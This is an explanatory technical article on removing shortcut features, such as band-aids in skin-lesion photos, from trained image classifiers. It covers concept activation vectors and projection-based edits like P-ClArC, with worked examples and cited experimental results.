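# Removing shortcut concepts from trained classifiers by projection and unit pruning

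## Shortcuts, and correcting a model after training

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. A neural network learns to do this from labelled examples, and training favours any feature that predicts the label in those examples, even if it is not a valid reason for the label. Researchers call such an invalid feature a shortcut. Examples include a watermark, a ruler at the edge of the frame, and the tint that one laboratory's stain gives its slides. The obvious remedy is to retrain the network on better data. Other methods require fewer resources. They leave the trained network's weights mostly unchanged and remove the shortcut from its internal computation, either by projecting out the direction that encodes it or by switching off the units that respond to it.

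### A skin-lesion classifier and its band-aids

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs a public archive of skin-lesion photographs. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) uses a downloaded copy in which 8,973 of the 19,298 benign lesions, but none of the 2,506 malignant ones, had a coloured elliptical patch next to them. Most papers call these patches band-aids, while Nauta and colleagues call them colour calibration charts. Either way, they have no bearing on whether the lesion is cancer.

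Nauta and colleagues took VGG16, a standard image network from 2014, and trained its final layers on these images. On the test set, it correctly classified 90.2% of the malignant lesions (its sensitivity) and 75.0% of the benign ones (its specificity). But its specificity was 99.9% on benign images that showed a patch and only 53.7% on those that didn't.

Part of that gap probably arises because the patches tend to appear in easier pictures. When Nauta and colleagues painted artificial skin over the patches, specificity on those same images fell to 78.8%, still far above 53.7%. More worryingly, when they pasted patches into 361 malignant test images, away from the lesion, sensitivity dropped from 88.6% to 19.1%. Painting skin over the same spots produced no such drop, which rules out the covered pixels as the cause. The shortcut may not explain the whole drop, though. A second network's sensitivity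 also fell, from 83.9% to 51.2%, even though it had been trained only on images with the patches painted out and so couldn't have learned the association. Nauta and colleagues suspect that an unfamiliar object made its predictions unreliable.

The test score did not reveal the problem because the test images were a random fifth of the same archive. They contained no malignant lesion with a patch, so relying on patches could only raise the score. *Class Artifact Compensation*, a page from Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute that developed several of the methods discussed later, explains that training and test data usually come from one corpus and share its biases, which leads developers to overestimate how well a model generalizes. The validation data that developers use to choose between models usually has the same biases.

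An artifact is the concrete thing in the input that serves as the shortcut, here the band-aid. An artifact sample is an input that contains it, and a clean sample is one that doesn't. Many papers call reliance on shortcuts "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the class in question, and sometimes on expert judgment. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that recognises horses partly by the hurdles they jump. Hurdles resemble stripes, which are a valid feature for recognising zebras.

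### Artifacts and backdoors

A backdoor is a shortcut that an attacker plants by adding a trigger, such as a small grey square, to training images from many classes and relabelling them all as one target class. A natural artifact appears alongside real evidence for its class. For example, the lesion beside the band-aid is benign and mostly looks benign. But in a backdoored image of a ship labelled "airplane", the trigger is the only evidence for "airplane", so the network has to learn to let it override everything else.

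*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) shows how differently artifacts and backdoors can appear inside a network. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and a grey patch three pixels wide. The artifact version had the patch on a quarter of the airplane pictures. The backdoor version had it on a tenth of all pictures, which were relabelled as airplanes. An existing backdoor detector then scored each image by how far it lay from its class average along the direction in which the class varied most. It separated the backdoored images perfectly (an area under the curve of 1.0) but did barely better than chance on the artifact images (just above 0.5). Both networks had under 50% accuracy on clean images, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. Still, it seems right that the artifact images were not outliers because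 they were ordinary airplanes with one extra feature.

The distinction matters for interpreting later results because some experiments on edits use backdoored models, where the trigger's effect is large and easy to measure. A dominant, isolated signal is probably easier to suppress than one that always appeared alongside valid features.

### Activations, units and directions

Every edit discussed here acts at one chosen layer, which splits the network in two. The layers up to and including that one turn an input x into a vector of m numbers, the activations a(x). The layers after it, the upper network g, turn those numbers into class scores:

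f(x) = g(a(x))

A unit is one coordinate of the activations, which is a neuron in a fully connected layer and a channel in a convolutional layer. A convolutional layer applies the same filters all over the image, so each channel holds a grid of values, which researchers often reduce to their mean or maximum.

An edit inserts a fixed function h between the two parts, so that the corrected model computes g(h(a(x))). The right h depends on how the network stores the artifact. The simplest assumption is that one unit responds to it, in which case h can set that unit to zero or to its mean (an ablation). Researchers more often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, given by a vector v of length one, and that adding the concept to an image moves its activations along v. The product vᵀa(x) then measures how much of the concept is present. For example, if two units have activations (3,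 4) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the product is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and the artifact is spread across both units. A projection resets this quantity and leaves the part of the activations perpendicular to v unchanged. Researchers estimate v from examples with and without the concept and call the result a concept activation vector, or CAV.

Ablation is a special case of projection, because resetting a single unit to a fixed value is a projection along that unit's axis. Both edits may therefore remove part of a valid feature if it has a component along the removed direction.

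### Retraining, fine-tuning, refitting and editing

The alternatives differ mainly in what they require. Several need group labels. A group is a combination of a class and the presence or absence of an artifact, such as "malignant with band-aid", so two classes and one artifact make four groups.

| Correction | What changes | Data and labels | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | All weights, from scratch | The whole training set, with artifact samples removed or altered | A complete training run |
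| Fine-tuning | Some or all weights, starting from the trained model | Training images, plus labels or masks for the artifact | Further passes of gradient training |
| Refitting the last layer | The final linear layer | A smaller set with equally many images from every group | A short training run on one layer |
| Post-hoc edit | A fixed operation on the activations | Images with and without the artifact | Forward passes, plus estimating a direction or finding units |

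Usage of "post-hoc" varies. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) applies it to any correction that starts from a trained model, including fine-tuning. In the narrower sense, a post-hoc edit involves no further training of the weights.

Fully retraining a classifier to remove a shortcut requires cleaning the training data first. Dropping every image with a band-aid would have removed 46% of Nauta and colleagues' benign lesions. They painted out the band-aids instead, which required a mask for each one and a second network, fine-tuned for 25 epochs, to fill in the skin.

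Fine-tuning takes fewer resources but can require many labels. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), a common method, gives extra weight during training to the groups the model handles worst, and needs a group label for every training and validation image. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the standard way to refit the last layer, relies on the network having also learned the valid features but given them too little weight in that layer. DFR needs fewer labels. Delzer and Bender report that the original experiment used a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data. However, the smallest group limits the size of the balanced set, because every other group has to be reduced to match it.

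DFR and Group DRO need examples from every group, so neither can work in the band-aid case, where the group "malignant with band-aid" is empty. A projection needs only one class that contains both clean samples and artifact samples, and the benign lesions include thousands of each. I think this is a stronger argument for the edit than its efficiency, since a model is probably most prone to learning a shortcut when no counterexample exists.

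The edit is also easy to make. Someone who has the model but not its training set can paste the artifact onto a few hundred new images, estimate the direction, and insert the projection before deployment or while the model is running. Removing the projection restores the original model exactly. Anders and colleagues state that projection will not improve generalization, because the weights do not adapt to other features. They see its value partly in diagnosis, since it gives a fairer estimate of how good the model is without the artifact.

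### Measuring a correction

Suppose a lesion classifier faces 1,000 test images, before and after an edit that works fairly well. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Images | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no band-aid | 400 | 340 (85%) | 340 (85%) |
| Benign, band-aid | 400 | 396 (99%) | 352 (88%) |
| Malignant, no band-aid | 190 | 152 (80%) | 152 (80%) |
| Malignant, band-aid | 10 | 2 (20%) | 7 (70%) |
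| All | 1,000 | 890 (89.0%) | 851 (85.1%) |

Overall accuracy fell by almost four points, although the edit worked as intended. Anders and colleagues warn that a successful correction lowers measured accuracy on data that still contains the artifact, so one can't tell from the drop alone whether an edit corrected the network or merely made it worse.

Accuracy on clean samples (clean accuracy) is 492 out of 590, or 83.4%, both before and after the edit. A drop would suggest that the edit had damaged valid features and predictions that needed no correction. Accuracy on artifact samples (artifact accuracy) falls from 97.1% to 87.6% because 400 of the 410 artifact samples are benign. With equal numbers of benign and malignant artifact samples, it would have risen from 59.5% to 79%. Artifact accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers built the test set. Many researchers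 paste the artifact onto every test image.

Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, rises from 20% to 70%. This measure shows a shortcut most clearly, but it is also the noisiest, because with ten images in the group, a single image changes it by ten points. Delzer and Bender deliberately created a harsher version of this problem. Most of their validation sets held 200 images, with two in each of the smallest groups, and they had to use these sets to choose each method's settings.

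Artifact relevance estimates how much a model's prediction relies on an artifact. An attribution method such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backwards through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the pixels to produce a heatmap. Artifact relevance is the share of the heatmap that falls on the artifact's region of the image. The measure requires a mask of that region, so it doesn't apply to a shortcut without a location, such as a colour cast over the whole picture. Anders and colleagues cite work showing that one can manipulate a model to make its heatmaps arbitrary without changing its predictions. A fall in artifact relevance is therefore best used to support evidence from a change in accuracy, not to replace it.

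### The recurring datasets

ISIC2019, the main real-world test for these edits, is a collection of dermoscopic images (magnified photographs) of benign and malignant skin lesions. Bareeva and colleagues work with band-aids, skin markers and light reflections, three artifacts that correlate with benign classes. The images contain many other artifacts. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) uses labels for seven types, including hair, gel bubbles and dark corners, though classifiers rather than people produced the labels for ISIC2019. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) adds masks for several types, including hair, ink markings and rulers.

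FunnyBirds consists of images of computer-generated birds, so researchers can add or remove an object without changing anything else. Bareeva and colleagues made two versions. In the first, they added a green box to a third of the training images of one class and flipped the labels, which made the box a backdoor. In the second, ten background objects serve as shortcuts for one class out of ten.

The Waterbirds dataset places photographed birds on new backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly over water and landbirds mostly over land. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Delzer and Bender use CelebA in two ways, first with an added watermark whose opacity correlates with whether the person is smiling, and then with gender as the shortcut for blond hair.

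Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases, from several hospitals whose slides differ in colour. If one hospital supplies most of the cancer cases, a classifier can use that hospital's slide colour as a shortcut for detecting cancer.

The version of ImageNet that most studies use contains everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, and it has shortcuts that nobody added deliberately. Anders and colleagues clustered heatmaps and found watermarks on pictures of cartons and garbage trucks, a grey border around pictures of mountain bikes, and mannequin heads above stoles.

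## Estimating the direction that encodes an artifact

Projection removes the component of the activations along a vector v, so its effect depends on how closely v matches the direction in which the artifact shifts the activations. The two main ways of estimating v can give very different vectors from the same images.

### Filters and patterns

Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) in 2018 to test how sensitive a network's predictions are to a concept that people can name. The usual method is to train a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the concept from those of images without it, and to take the classifier's weight vector as the CAV. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets of activations and points towards the set with the concept. The classifier is most often a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places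 the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call such a weight vector a filter CAV and argue that it is often a poor estimate of the concept's direction. A filter is a good way of combining the units to predict the label q, which is 1 if the artifact is present and 0 if it isn't. An edit needs the reverse, namely how much each unit changes when the label changes. Their alternative, the pattern CAV, comes from fitting each unit's activation as a linear function of the label:

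v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

For a label q with two values, the covariance divided by the variance of q is the mean activations with the artifact minus the mean without it. If a share p of the images contains the artifact, the covariance is p(1 − p) times this difference and the variance is p(1 − p), so the factor cancels. Dividing the difference by its length gives the unit vector used in the projection.

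With ordinary least squares, the filter is Σ⁻¹cov(a, q), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Apart from its length, the filter is therefore the pattern multiplied by Σ⁻¹. The two estimates point the same way if the units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but the units of a trained network rarely meet both conditions.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two units with activations (q + n, n), where q is 1 if the image contains the artifact and 0 otherwise, and n is something unrelated to the artifact, such as skin brightness. Adding the artifact to an image raises the first activation by 1 and doesn't change the second, so the true direction is (1, 0).

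Subtracting the second unit from the first gives exactly q, so the perfect filter is (1, −1). The second unit contains no information about the artifact, but it gets as large a weight as the first because it cancels the noise. The pattern is (1, 0) because n is independent of q, which makes the second unit's covariance with the label zero.

Now project out each vector, resetting its component to zero:

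- Without the filter component, the activations are (q + n, n) − (q/2)(1, −1) = (q/2 + n, q/2 + n).
- Without the pattern component, they are (0, n).

The first edit leaves q in the activations and adds q/2 to the second unit, which did not depend on the artifact before. A check with the original linear classifier would miss this because the difference between the units is now zero for every image. The second edit leaves only n.

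However, removing the pattern component also changes clean images. A clean image starts at (n, n). Removing the filter component leaves it unchanged, but removing the pattern component deletes n from the first unit. This does damage if the upper network used n in that unit for something valid.

Pahde and colleagues derive a more general version, in which both units also have independent noise with variance σ². When the shared noise has variance 1 and lies at 45 degrees to the artifact direction, as it does here, the weight vector with the least noise is (1, −1) for σ = 0 and (1, −1/3) for σ = 1. Logistic regression and SVMs both favour such vectors, so a filter deviates most from the artifact direction when the units share most of their noise.

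Scale causes a second problem. If one unit's activations become ten times larger, the pattern's coordinate for that unit correctly becomes ten times larger too. But the unit's weight in an unpenalised logistic regression becomes ten times smaller, because the larger activations need less weight to produce the same output. For example, suppose the true direction and the filter are both (1, 1). After the first unit's activations grow tenfold, the true direction is (10, 1) and the filter is (0.1, 1), which is almost perpendicular to it. Rescaling the units before fitting reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that researchers commonly skip this step.

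### How well the estimates match the true change

One can test a CAV by adding the artifact to an image and measuring how the activations move. The cosine between this displacement and the CAV is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Pahde and colleagues ran this test at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, using skin lesions with pasted timestamps, hand radiographs with increased brightness, and FunnyBirds. The pattern matched the displacement better than the filter did at every layer on all three datasets. The filter was better at separating images with the artifact from those without it, which is what its training optimises. A filter may therefore be better for detecting an artifact. Bareeva and colleagues use a pattern as the direction to remove and a filter, an SVM, to decide whether an image contains the artifact.

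They also measured alignment at the last convolutional layer of three older image networks, estimating the CAV from two sources of examples. The first source was generated pairs of images that differed only in the artifact, with 1,000 pairs for each artifact. For FunnyBirds, they rendered the same scene with and without the green box. For ISIC2019, they cut artifacts out of real photographs and laid them over clean ones. The second source was ordinary images from the dataset, some with the artifact and some without.

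With generated pairs in ResNet18, the cosine for the green box was 0.824 for the pattern and 0.101 for the filter. For reflections in ISIC2019, the cosines were 0.617 and 0.343. Each cell below gives the pattern's value first and then the filter's, rounded to two decimals.

| Network | Examples | Green box | Reflection | Band-aid | Skin marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Generated pairs | 0.82 / 0.10 | 0.62 / 0.34 | 0.41 / 0.22 | 0.41 / 0.17 |
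| ResNet18 | Ordinary images | 0.56 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.33 | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.19 / 0.09 |
| VGG16 | Generated pairs | 0.78 / 0.13 | 0.92 / 0.18 | 0.59 / 0.13 | 0.61 / 0.13 |
| VGG16 | Ordinary images | 0.35 / 0.12 | 0.89 / 0.43 | 0.48 / 0.24 | 0.44 / 0.12 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Generated pairs | 0.86 / 0.04 | 0.66 / 0.09 | 0.45 / 0.05 | 0.44 / 0.09 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Ordinary images | 0.85 / 0.00 | 0.33 / 0.42 | −0.08 / 0.08 | −0.01 / 0.06 |

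The squares of these cosines estimate how much of the artifact a projection can remove. If v makes an angle θ with the displacement, projecting out v removes a share cos²θ of the displacement's squared length. In ResNet18, the pattern from generated pairs would remove about 68% for the green box and 38% for the reflection, while the filter would remove about 1% and 12%, respectively. For band-aids, even the pattern would remove only about 16%. These shares are rough because they come from average cosines, and they don't show how much the upper network relies on what remains.

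A single direction that does much better would be hard to find. With paired images, the difference of the means equals the average displacement, so the test roughly compares each image's displacement with that average. A cosine of 0.41 then mostly reflects how much the effect of band-aids on the activations varies between images. The pairs are also imperfect. Bareeva and colleagues point out that the green box can hide the bird's beak, in which case the displacement also includes the loss of the beak.

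The filter sometimes matches the displacement better than the pattern does. In EfficientNet-B0 with ordinary images, it did so for all three ISIC2019 artifacts, and the pattern for band-aids was almost perpendicular to the displacement. This is probably because images with and without band-aids also differ in other ways. If n in the worked example is higher by c, on average, in images with the artifact, the pattern becomes (1 + c, c), because averaging removes only noise that is unrelated to the label. The filter remains (1, −1).

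Better alignment did help in a related method that Pahde and colleagues tested, which fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the CAV. In VGG16, the share of the heatmap on a pasted timestamp fell from 62% to 55% with an SVM filter and to 26% with a pattern. In ResNet18, this share barely changed, falling from 30% to 29% or 28%. However, accuracy on test images that all had a timestamp rose from 54% to 59% with the filter and to 73% with the pattern, while clean accuracy fell from 84% to 82% and 76%, respectively.

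### Examples, layer, pooling and number of directions

The images with and without the artifact should normally come from a single class. Otherwise the difference between their means includes the difference between the classes. In the archive that Nauta and colleagues used, about a fifth of the images without a band-aid were malignant, but none of the images with a band-aid were. A pattern estimated from the whole archive would equal the band-aid's displacement plus about 0.2 times the difference between the average benign and malignant lesions. Projecting out this pattern would remove some of the evidence the classifier is supposed to use.

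This may also explain part of the gap between generated pairs and ordinary images. Bareeva and colleagues took the clean image in each ISIC2019 pair from the classes associated with the artifact, but they describe no such restriction for the ordinary images.

Estimating the direction from one class can still confound the artifact with other features. Within the benign class, for example, band-aids may accompany easier pictures or paler skin. This approach also assumes that the artifact moves the activations in the same direction for the other classes, which is hard to check if those classes contain no examples of it. One way to test this is to paste the artifact onto their images.

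The second choice is the layer. Early layers represent simple features such as colours and edges, and later ones represent more abstract features. Pahde and colleagues corrected VGG16 after its eleventh convolutional layer for timestamps and brightness and after its twelfth for band-aids. A colour cast from one hospital's slides may be easier to isolate in an earlier layer. Delzer and Bender searched over the layer, the class that supplies the examples, and the type of CAV. Their validation sets were so small that the search could easily have picked the wrong layer by chance.

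The choice of whether to pool arises only in convolutional layers. For a photograph of the usual size, the last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 channels of 14 × 14 values, so a direction that covers every position has 100,352 coordinates. Taking the mean or maximum of each channel before estimating the direction reduces this to 512. Delzer and Bender found no stated reason for pooling in the work that first used it for these corrections, but they suggest that it reduces noise. It also saves memory. Pooling probably suits a band-aid, which can appear anywhere beside the lesion, while keeping the positions makes more sense for a watermark that is always in the same corner.

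Finally, one direction may not be enough. With several artifacts, Bareeva and colleagues estimate one CAV for each and remove every component in the space the CAVs span. The same approach could handle one artifact that takes several forms, such as band-aids of different colours, if someone sorts the examples by form. Each additional direction removes more of the artifact, but also any valid feature that lies along that direction.

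### Where artifact labels come from

All of these estimates require labels that show which images contain the artifact. In experiments with inserted artifacts, the labels are known by construction. For a real artifact, people can label the images by hand, or group the model's heatmaps and label whole groups at once.

The standard tool for the second approach is spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It starts with a heatmap for every image, over either the pixels or the units of a deeper layer. It then connects each heatmap to its nearest neighbours and gives each connection a weight that falls with distance. These weights are used to build a matrix called the graph Laplacian, whose first few eigenvectors give each image a short list of coordinates. An ordinary clustering algorithm groups the images by those coordinates, and a person inspects the clusters and decides which ones represent a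 shortcut.

Delzer and Bender illustrated the method with handwritten digits. They coloured half of the zeros red and left all the other digits white. The heatmaps for the zeros fell into two distinct clusters, one for colour and one for shape.

The method worked much less well on harder data. Delzer and Bender couldn't obtain usable labels for four of their nine dataset versions, even after trying several layers, four clustering algorithms and manual inspection of the clusters. The four were both versions in which gender was the shortcut for blond hair, the Camelyon17 version with the stronger link between hospital and cancer, and one of the two watermark versions (their text and results table are inconsistent about which). Gender is difficult because a network can infer it from many smaller features, such as a beard, makeup or chin shape, so the heatmaps don't form two clear groups.

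On some of the other datasets, the clusters were acceptable only after extensive tuning. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the artifact could have found the same clusters. This is a serious limitation, because much of the reason for using the method is to find unknown artifacts.

Random labelling mistakes do little harm to a pattern. If a share e₁ of the images labelled as artifact samples are really clean, and a share e₂ of those labelled clean really contain the artifact, the difference between the means shrinks to (1 − e₁ − e₂) times its true value but keeps its direction. Mistakes that follow some other feature rotate it, and clustering is likely to produce such mistakes. A heatmap shows what the model used, so an image with a faint artifact that barely affected the prediction may end up in the clean cluster. After projection and fine-tuning, the average accuracy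 over the four groups was lower with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones on four of the five remaining datasets, by up to nine points.

Having few examples also makes the estimated direction less accurate. In Delzer and Bender's most skewed datasets, each class had only eight training images in its smaller group. The mean of eight images has a standard error of about 0.35 standard deviations in every unit. Across 512 independent units, the error vector would be about eight standard deviations long. If the artifact shifted the activations by the same distance, the estimated direction would be about 45 degrees off. Real units are correlated, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows why pasting an artifact onto many clean images can be worth the effort.

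### Separating correlated concepts

Concepts that often occur together tend to get similar CAVs. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) estimated a pattern-based CAV for each of CelebA's 40 attributes. They found groups of attributes with similar directions, such as "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open", while attributes that rarely occur together, such as "mustache" and "makeup", had opposite ones. Removing one of these directions also alters the others.

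Their remedy is to estimate all the directions together and penalise any overlap:

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV is the error of the ordinary pattern fit, and each row of C is one CAV. The matrix CCᵀ contains the cosines between every pair of CAVs, so the penalty is zero when they are all perpendicular. For two CAVs with a cosine of 0.6, the penalty is 2 × 0.6² = 0.72. α weights the penalty, and a further factor β can raise it for chosen pairs.

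Erogullari and colleagues tested how well each direction still separates images with and without its concept when the penalty is applied. On CelebA with VGG16, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 made the directions almost perfectly perpendicular without reducing average separation. Much larger values reduced it sharply, because the penalty then outweighs the fit to the data. The effect varied by concept, with separation improving most for "pale skin" and worsening most for "young".

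They then tested the new directions by projecting them out of VGG16. They added a timestamp to 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others, making the timestamp a shortcut for blond hair. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. The ordinary pattern for the timestamp should therefore contain about 0.4 times the displacement caused by the box. Projecting out this pattern improved accuracy only slightly on test images with a timestamp and considerably reduced accuracy on clean ones. Projecting out the perpendicular directions instead gave a model that did well on both test sets.

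This result is encouraging, but it comes from one inserted artifact in one network, and the baseline may have been weak. Erogullari and colleagues draw their examples from images of all classes, so the ordinary timestamp direction probably included some of the difference between blond and other hair. Taking the examples from a single class would have removed that part of the direction, but not the part due to the box.

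Separation is unreliable evidence that a direction is right, because filters separate images better than patterns do but tend to match the true displacement less well. The true directions also don't have to be perpendicular. In the worked example, n moves both units equally, along (1, 1), and the filter, (1, −1), is perpendicular to that. Forcing the artifact direction to be perpendicular to n would therefore give the filter, and projecting it out would protect n in clean images but leave q/2 in both units.

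The penalty therefore seems most useful when two directions overlap only because their concepts occur together in the data. With labels for both concepts, one could also fit the activations to the two labels at once. Each concept then gets its own vector, estimated with the other concept held constant, and the vectors can still overlap if the network represents the concepts that way.

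## Projecting the artifact direction out of the activations

Given an estimate of the artifact direction, the simplest correction is to set the artifact component of every input to the level of a typical clean image. Anders and colleagues call this edit projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC). They posted the work as a preprint in 2019 and published it in *Information Fusion* in 2022.

### The formula and a worked example

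Let a be the activations of an input at the chosen layer and v the artifact direction, with length one. The anchor z is the mean of the activations over a set of clean samples. The corrected activations are

a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

The product vᵀ(a − z) is the amount by which the input's artifact component exceeds the clean average. The edit subtracts that amount along v, so every input ends up with the same artifact component, vᵀz.

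Bareeva and colleagues derive the formula by minimising ½‖a′ − a‖² under the condition vᵀ(a′ − z) = 0. Introducing a Lagrange multiplier λ for the condition and setting the derivative to zero gives a′ = a − λv, so the change lies along v. Substituting this into the condition gives λ = vᵀ(a − z), and hence the formula. This is the smallest change by distance in activation space, but the class scores may still change a lot if the upper network is very sensitive to v.

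Suppose a layer has two units, the artifact direction v is (1, 0), and the upper network adds the two activations to get a score. A positive score means "benign" and a negative score means "malignant". The activations of clean images have a component of 0.5 along v.

- A clean malignant lesion has activations (0.5, −2) and a score of −1.5, which is correct.
- A band-aid next to it raises the first activation by 3. The activations are now (3.5, −2) and the score is +1.5, so the prediction flips to benign.
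- The projection finds an excess of 3.5 − 0.5 = 3 and subtracts 3 × (1, 0). The activations return to (0.5, −2) and the score to −1.5.

### Choosing the anchor

A textbook projection would set the component along v to zero, which can change the scores of clean images. In networks such as VGG16 the activations are never negative, so their average along v over clean images is usually some way from zero, and the upper network learned its thresholds with that average present. In the example, setting the component to zero would lower the score of a typical clean image by 0.5. A benign lesion at (0.5, −0.3) would drop from 0.2 to −0.3 and be classified as malignant, although the image has no band-aid. Using the clean mean as the anchor keeps its score at 0.2.

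When the upper network is linear, the anchor only adds a constant to the score. The corrected score in the example is a₂ + 0.5, so an image counts as benign if its second activation is above −0.5. If half of the benign images have a band-aid and the anchor is the average over all benign images, the anchor's component becomes 2, the threshold drops to −2, and many more lesions count as benign.

Anders and colleagues discuss the choice of anchor for a two-class logistic regression. If the anchor is the mean of the clean samples in the artifact's class, clean samples keep their scores, but the corrected boundary lies closer to that class than to the other. This is probably because the model relied on the artifact for part of its evidence and so scores clean samples from that class too low. Averaging over all samples of the class, with and without the artifact, moves the boundary towards the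 middle but also changes the scores of clean samples, which the edit was meant to preserve.

### Adding the edit to a network

The edit can be an extra layer after the chosen one. This layer needs to store only v and the number vᵀz, and it computes one inner product and one subtraction per input.

If the next operation is linear, with weights W and biases b, one can instead fold the edit into it:

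W′ = W − (Wv)vᵀ

b′ = b + (vᵀz)Wv

In the example, the weights (1, 1) and bias 0 become (0, 1) and 0.5. The folded network runs as fast as the original, but undoing the edit requires a copy of the old weights. A nonlinear step in between, such as max pooling, generally rules out folding. (Anders and colleagues print the anchor term with a minus sign in one passage, which would reset the component to −vᵀz. Their derivation has the plus sign used here.)

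Either way, the edit changes the activations before the upper network computes any class score. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Hope to Safety* that the edit therefore can't be limited to one class.

### What the edit assumes

The projection restores the clean prediction exactly if the artifact moves the activations only along v and clean samples don't vary along v. The second condition holds if all other concepts lie in directions perpendicular to v, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption.

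The example shows how each condition can fail. If the band-aid also raised the second activation by 2, the malignant lesion would move to (3.5, 0). The projection would bring it back only to (0.5, 0), and with a score of +0.5 it would still be classified as benign. Or suppose clean images vary along v for a valid reason. A clean benign lesion at (1.5, −1) has a score of 0.5, but the projection moves it to (0.5, −1), which lowers its score to −0.5 and changes its classification to malignant. A better estimate of v can fix the first problem, but not the second if the network uses one direction for both the artifact and a valid feature. This is one way the edit lowers clean accuracy.

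### Several artifacts at once

With k artifacts, let V be the matrix whose columns are their directions. The smallest change that resets all k components is

a′ = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)

Bareeva and colleagues derive this the same way, with one condition per artifact. They take z as the mean over samples that contain none of the artifacts, so fewer images qualify as the number of artifacts grows.

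The inverse in the joint formula corrects for overlap between the directions. For example, with v₁ = (1, 0, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), activations (1, 1, 5), and an anchor of zero, projecting out v₁ gives (0, 1, 5). Projecting out v₂ from that result gives (−0.48, 0.36, 5), which has a component along v₁ again. The joint formula gives (0, 0, 5).

Nearly parallel directions are a problem because the formula removes both their common direction and the direction of the small difference between them, which may be little more than estimation error.

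### The original experiments

Anders and colleagues tested the edit on four datasets. They estimated v from images of a single class. Because they used an SVM, their directions were filters rather than patterns, which are usually better aligned.

Anders and colleagues assigned a different colour to each of the ten handwritten digits in MNIST and tinted 20% of each digit's images with its colour. They trained a small convolutional network on these images and removed one colour at a time, either at the input or after the first convolutional layer. Then they tinted none, half or all of the test images, regardless of digit. On the tinted test sets, the corrected network was more accurate than the original on average, but its accuracy still fell as the share of tinted images rose, and the results varied widely between colours. They suspect that a direction estimated from one digit doesn't always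 carry over to the others.

As a control, projecting out random directions reduced accuracy far below that of the original network. This is odd, because a single random direction should account for very little of a coloured digit's 2,352 input values. One possible explanation is that the random vectors did not have length one, in which case the formula can magnify a component instead of removing it.

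**Skin lesions.** For ISIC2019 they fine-tuned VGG16, which reached 82.15% accuracy on a held-out tenth of the images. They estimated the band-aid direction from images of melanocytic nevi (moles), the benign class in which the band-aids occur. They then added this direction to the activations of every image, rather than pasting band-aids into the images, and applied the projection. Each cell below gives the mean probability of the image's true class, then that of "nevus".

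| Where the edit acts | Unaltered images | Direction added | Direction added, then projected out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.38 / 0.00 | 0.83 / 0.54 |
| Layer 4 | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.30 / 0.94 | 0.96 / 0.52 |
| Layer 10 | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.11 / 0.94 | 0.96 / 0.52 |

The large recovery in the last column comes from a test that is close to circular. For any vector v and any number c, projecting v out of a + cv gives the same result as projecting it out of a, so the edit cancels whatever someone adds along v, even if v has nothing to do with band-aids. In the input row, adding the direction lowered the probability of "nevus" to zero, so the direction can't have been a useful band-aid direction, but the projection still undid most of the damage.

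Anders and colleagues recognise this limit, so they also report the effect of adding the direction. At layers 4 and 10, adding it pushed predictions strongly towards "nevus", so v encoded something the network associates with that class. Heatmaps for three sample images suggest that at layer 10 this was the band-aid, since relevance moved from the band-aids to the moles. At layer 4, the moles sometimes lost relevance too. The probabilities in the table come from the training images and don't measure whether the network correctly diagnoses a malignant lesion beside a band-aid.

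**ImageNet.** They ran the same kind of test on a pretrained VGG16, using 100 of the 1,000 classes, and divided each image's class scores by the largest absolute score. For the mannequin heads in "stole" pictures, adding the direction at layer 4 lowered the mean score of the true class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the mean "stole" score from 0.11 to 0.53. The projection brought them to 0.87 and 0.11. On unaltered images, the projection changed the mean scores by no more than 0.03, which is better evidence because it shows that the edit did little harm to clean predictions.

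The best layer depended on the artifact. In the heatmaps, the projection was more precise at layer 4 for artifacts with a fixed position, such as the grey border around mountain bikes. Removing mannequin heads and bare upper bodies (in "swimming trunks") required layer 10. All the "stole" pictures with rounded corners show the same person in the same blue stole, so the examples could not separate the corners from the garment. At layer 4 the projection reduced the relevance of the corners, but at layer 10 it mainly reduced the stole's relevance instead.

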